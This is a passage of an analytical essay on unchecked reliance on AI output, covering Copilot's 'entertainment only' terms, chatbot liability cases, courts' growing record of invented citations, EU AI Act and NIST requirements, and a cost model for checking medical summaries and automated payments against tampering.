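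Lawyers have also taken up AI quickly. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. These figures don't measure how often they checked the answers.

For "Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence" (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Only 46% of all respondents said they were willing to trust AI. Stated trust is therefore a poor guide to whether people rely on a system. The 66% is a share of employees, so it doesn't show what share of answers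 went unchecked.

Records of behaviour support this too. Most of the coding sessions exposed by Liu and colleagues' decoy routers were running without human approval, although people who route their work through a stranger's badly secured machine may be less careful than most.

One could defend the prediction by arguing that people use models because the models have become trustworthy enough. This is plausible for Anthropic's code, but it does not explain why lawyers were still filing invented cases in 2026, three years after Judge Castel's widely reported fine.

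### Copilot, "for entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft (2025) put the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" into its consumer terms, effective 24 October 2025. It also wrote "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" and told people to use the product at their own risk. The entertainment sentence became news in April 2026. According to Windows Latest (2026), Microsoft then said it intended Copilot for all uses, not only entertainment.

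Microsoft called the phrase "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing, and promised to change it in the next update. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Says You Should Take Copilot Seriously but Not Literally* compared the archived versions and found that the explanation was only partly right. The first terms, from February 2023, described the online services as "for entertainment purposes". Microsoft added the word "only" and the warning about important advice in October 2025, when it was already selling Copilot throughout its office software.

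The terms did not apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office work, unless a particular app said so. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* explains that individuals and businesses had different terms under the same product name. By the end of June 2026 the business version had more than 30 million paying users, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Microsoft відмовилася від окремої домашньої версії Copilot і інтегрувала її в офісну* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

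It is unclear whether Microsoft has kept its promise. Microsoft's *Updates* summarises changes to its general Services Agreement that took effect on 30 September 2026. Microsoft renamed the Copilot section and clarified which versions it covers, but the summary does not mention the entertainment sentence, which was in the separate Copilot terms. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported in August that Microsoft was combining the consumer and office apps while keeping personal and work accounts separate. The terms that govern an answer may now depend on which account the user has open.

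Microsoft's Services Agreement has a more useful condition. Users may not let the AI services make decisions that could seriously affect someone's legal position, finances, job or rights "without appropriate human oversight", according to the 30 September version quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The condition depends on how the output is used, so the same model can write a joke unsupervised but needs human oversight to refuse a loan. The agreement also limits the damages a customer can recover to one month's fee, or $10 for a free service.

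Other providers do not use the word "entertainment" but give similar advice. OpenAI asks consumers not to treat output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice, and Anthropic asks them to confirm its accuracy independently before relying on it. These warnings leave checking to the user. Microsoft's Copilot terms go further for automated tasks, making the user "solely responsible" with no exception for tasks that someone altered in transit.

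### When a company answers for its chatbot

A warning does not always protect the company that displays the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly answered that he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket, but linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this argument "remarkable".

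The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded about C$650 in damages. The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says that the decision created no new law and does not bind English courts, but that they would probably reason in much the same way.

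In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the document he was asking about, and he soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. The judge held that a reasonable reader in those circumstances would not have taken the answer as fact.

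OpenAI would have won without the warnings, because the judge also found that Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI or any damages he could recover. The case is therefore weak support for the idea that a disclaimer is enough. Probably the most important difference from *Moffatt* is that Riehl did not believe the answer, while Air Canada's customer spent money relying on it.

Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* is useful for the cases in between. A company chooses where its chatbot appears, what it invites people to ask and which records it can see. A customer has more reason to rely on a chatbot that greets them by name inside their own account than on one that looks up office hours on a public page. It is still unclear how much protection a warning gives when the chatbot is inside a customer's account.

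### Invented citations in court

Courts have the longest record of what happens when people use model output without checking it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in cases where someone relied on material invented by a model. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-software firm Vaquill (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's separate count of British cases, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 in late October, including suspected as well as confirmed cases.

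The number of entries in the database has tripled in under ten months, but it doesn't measure how often filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, judges and opponents now look for fakes, and the database leaves out fakes that nobody notices. In some entries, the use of AI is only implied.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises an analysis by the firm LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Checking that each case exists would therefore catch only about half of the errors.

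People without lawyers accounted for 60% of the US cases. Consequences ranged from a warning to suspension, and recorded fines totaled more than $1.15 million. That would average only about $1,000 per case across the 1,100 US cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026.

A 2026 ruling was much harsher. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher*, a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, the lawyer's reply contained another false citation. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. On 5 February, Judge Failla entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October, the judge ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

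Judge Failla objected to a lawyer's repeated refusal to verify what he filed, not to the use of AI. Her ruling supports people who put responsibility first, but it exposes a weakness in their view, because the heaviest penalty fell on his client, who had hired a professional to do the checking.

Another New York case shows that a name on a document may prove little. In *LiveVideo*, a judge found that a lawyer had let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief still contained a line in which an AI tool offered "a revised and more coherent version of the text". Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) traces the later sanctions, including an award of fees in June 2026. The login was genuine and the brief had the lawyer's typed signature, so the court had a correct record of whose account had sent it, but nobody responsible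 had read it.

Some courts now explicitly require citations to be checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new US state rule under which filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer who uses one still has to check its answers.

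### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk uses of AI. AI is high-risk when it is used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring, marking exams, scoring credit or assessing asylum claims, or when it forms part of certain regulated products, including many medical devices. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for listed purposes from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, largely because the technical standards were not ready.

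Under Article 12, a high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life. The company that makes it and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stay aware of their tendency to defer to it. Experiments with radiologists suggest that awareness alone won't be enough to prevent that deference.

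Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The maker must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act sets no general minimum. The system must also resist output tampering by unauthorised outsiders who exploit its weaknesses. If it continues to learn after release, its maker must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later operation, which is a form of recursive pollution.

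Neither provision fits the problem exactly. It is debatable whether a router's operator is an "unauthorised" outsider who exploits a weakness in the system, because the developer chooses the router and lets it handle the traffic. The rule on feedback does not cover a new model whose developer collects an older model's mistakes from the web.

Many serious uses also fall outside the Act's high-risk list. The list includes some AI that helps judges research the law, but not a lawyer's use of a chatbot to write a brief. It includes credit scoring, but paying a supplier's invoice or installing software does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

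### NIST's seven characteristics

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader approach in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which organisations may use or ignore. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Such a system is

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
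- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. It holds that a secure system that gives wrong answers is not trustworthy, and that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic. NIST also accepts that the characteristics can conflict and that their importance depends on the setting. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so the framework alone cannot be used to determine whether a particular model is good enough for a particular hospital.

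Security in the framework includes integrity in the usual sense of protection against unauthorised change. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI also uses "information integrity", which instead concerns whether information is trustworthy, separates fact from opinion and makes its uncertainty clear. A supplier could meet a requirement for one kind of integrity and neglect the other, so a contract that uses the word should define it.

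### What would reveal a changed answer

If somebody changes a dose in a medical summary from 5 to 50 milligrams between the model and the ward, the provider's warning would appear beside the wrong dose exactly as it would beside the correct one. A ruling like *Moffatt* might help an injured patient win compensation, and would spare them having to explain how the model works, but it would not alert the nurse to the error.

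Someone required to verify the output could catch a changed dose by comparing it with the patient's record or a drug reference, but would probably not notice that a warning had been removed.

The EU's logs could expose the change if the model's operator records the text it sent, the hospital records the text it received, and someone compares the two, since each log alone would look normal. But for most systems the Act does not require the log to contain the text, and people usually read logs after something has gone wrong. The cybersecurity duty might lead a supplier to sign its answers, which would reveal the change before the nurse acted, but the Act leaves the method to the supplier. A careful hospital using NIST's framework would ask whether it could detect an altered dose, but it would have to work out the answer itself.

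### What four uses call for

A safeguard is worth having when it prevents more loss than it costs. Let p be the chance that an output is bad, s the share of bad outputs that the safeguard stops, L the loss from acting on a bad one, and c the cost of the safeguard each time. The condition is

c < psL

Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers, one payment instruction in 2,000 is wrong, and acting on a wrong one loses the whole sum. A reviewer who costs $5 per payment and catches half of the errors is worth the cost only for payments above $20,000. An automatic check against approved invoices that also catches half, but costs one cent, is worth running on payments above $40. Cheap software checks should therefore cover every payment, and people should review the large or unusual ones.

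Ordinary error rates understate the danger from tampering because attackers choose their targets. They have little reason to alter a joke, but a payment instruction is worth altering as soon as they can reach it. They can also keep the amount below the limit for review, so a signature is especially useful on payment instructions.

Software can compare the payee and amount in a payment instruction with an invoice, so it matters little which model produced the instruction. But no reference contains the correct summary of a patient's medical history, so a hospital using a model's summary has to rely partly on its earlier tests, which apply only to the model and version it tested. The signature should cover the whole summary, including the prose.

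An email draft needs fewer safeguards because its sender reads it and usually knows what it should contain. But if the email gives a customer new bank details, the company should treat those details as part of a payment.

The combinations below are a judgement based on this comparison of costs and the evidence on what each safeguard catches; neither the EU nor NIST prescribes them. Until providers sign whole answers in a form customers can verify, a hospital or company can come closest to meeting the requirements in the two demanding rows by running an open model on its own machines.

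| Use | Proof of source | Integrity | Content checks | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke | None | None | A glance before sharing it | Whoever shares it |
| A draft email | None | An ordinary secure connection | The sender reads it and checks names, figures and dates | The sender |
| A medical summary | Proof that the model and version are those the hospital tested | A signature on the whole text | Software compares doses and allergies with the record, and a clinician looks for omissions | A named clinician for the decision, the hospital for the system |
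| An automatic payment | Proof of which system issued the instruction, with the exact model less important | A signature on the instruction, verified before any money moves | Software matches payee and amount to an approved invoice, and a person reviews large or unusual payments | The company that authorised the agent, with a named person for exceptions |
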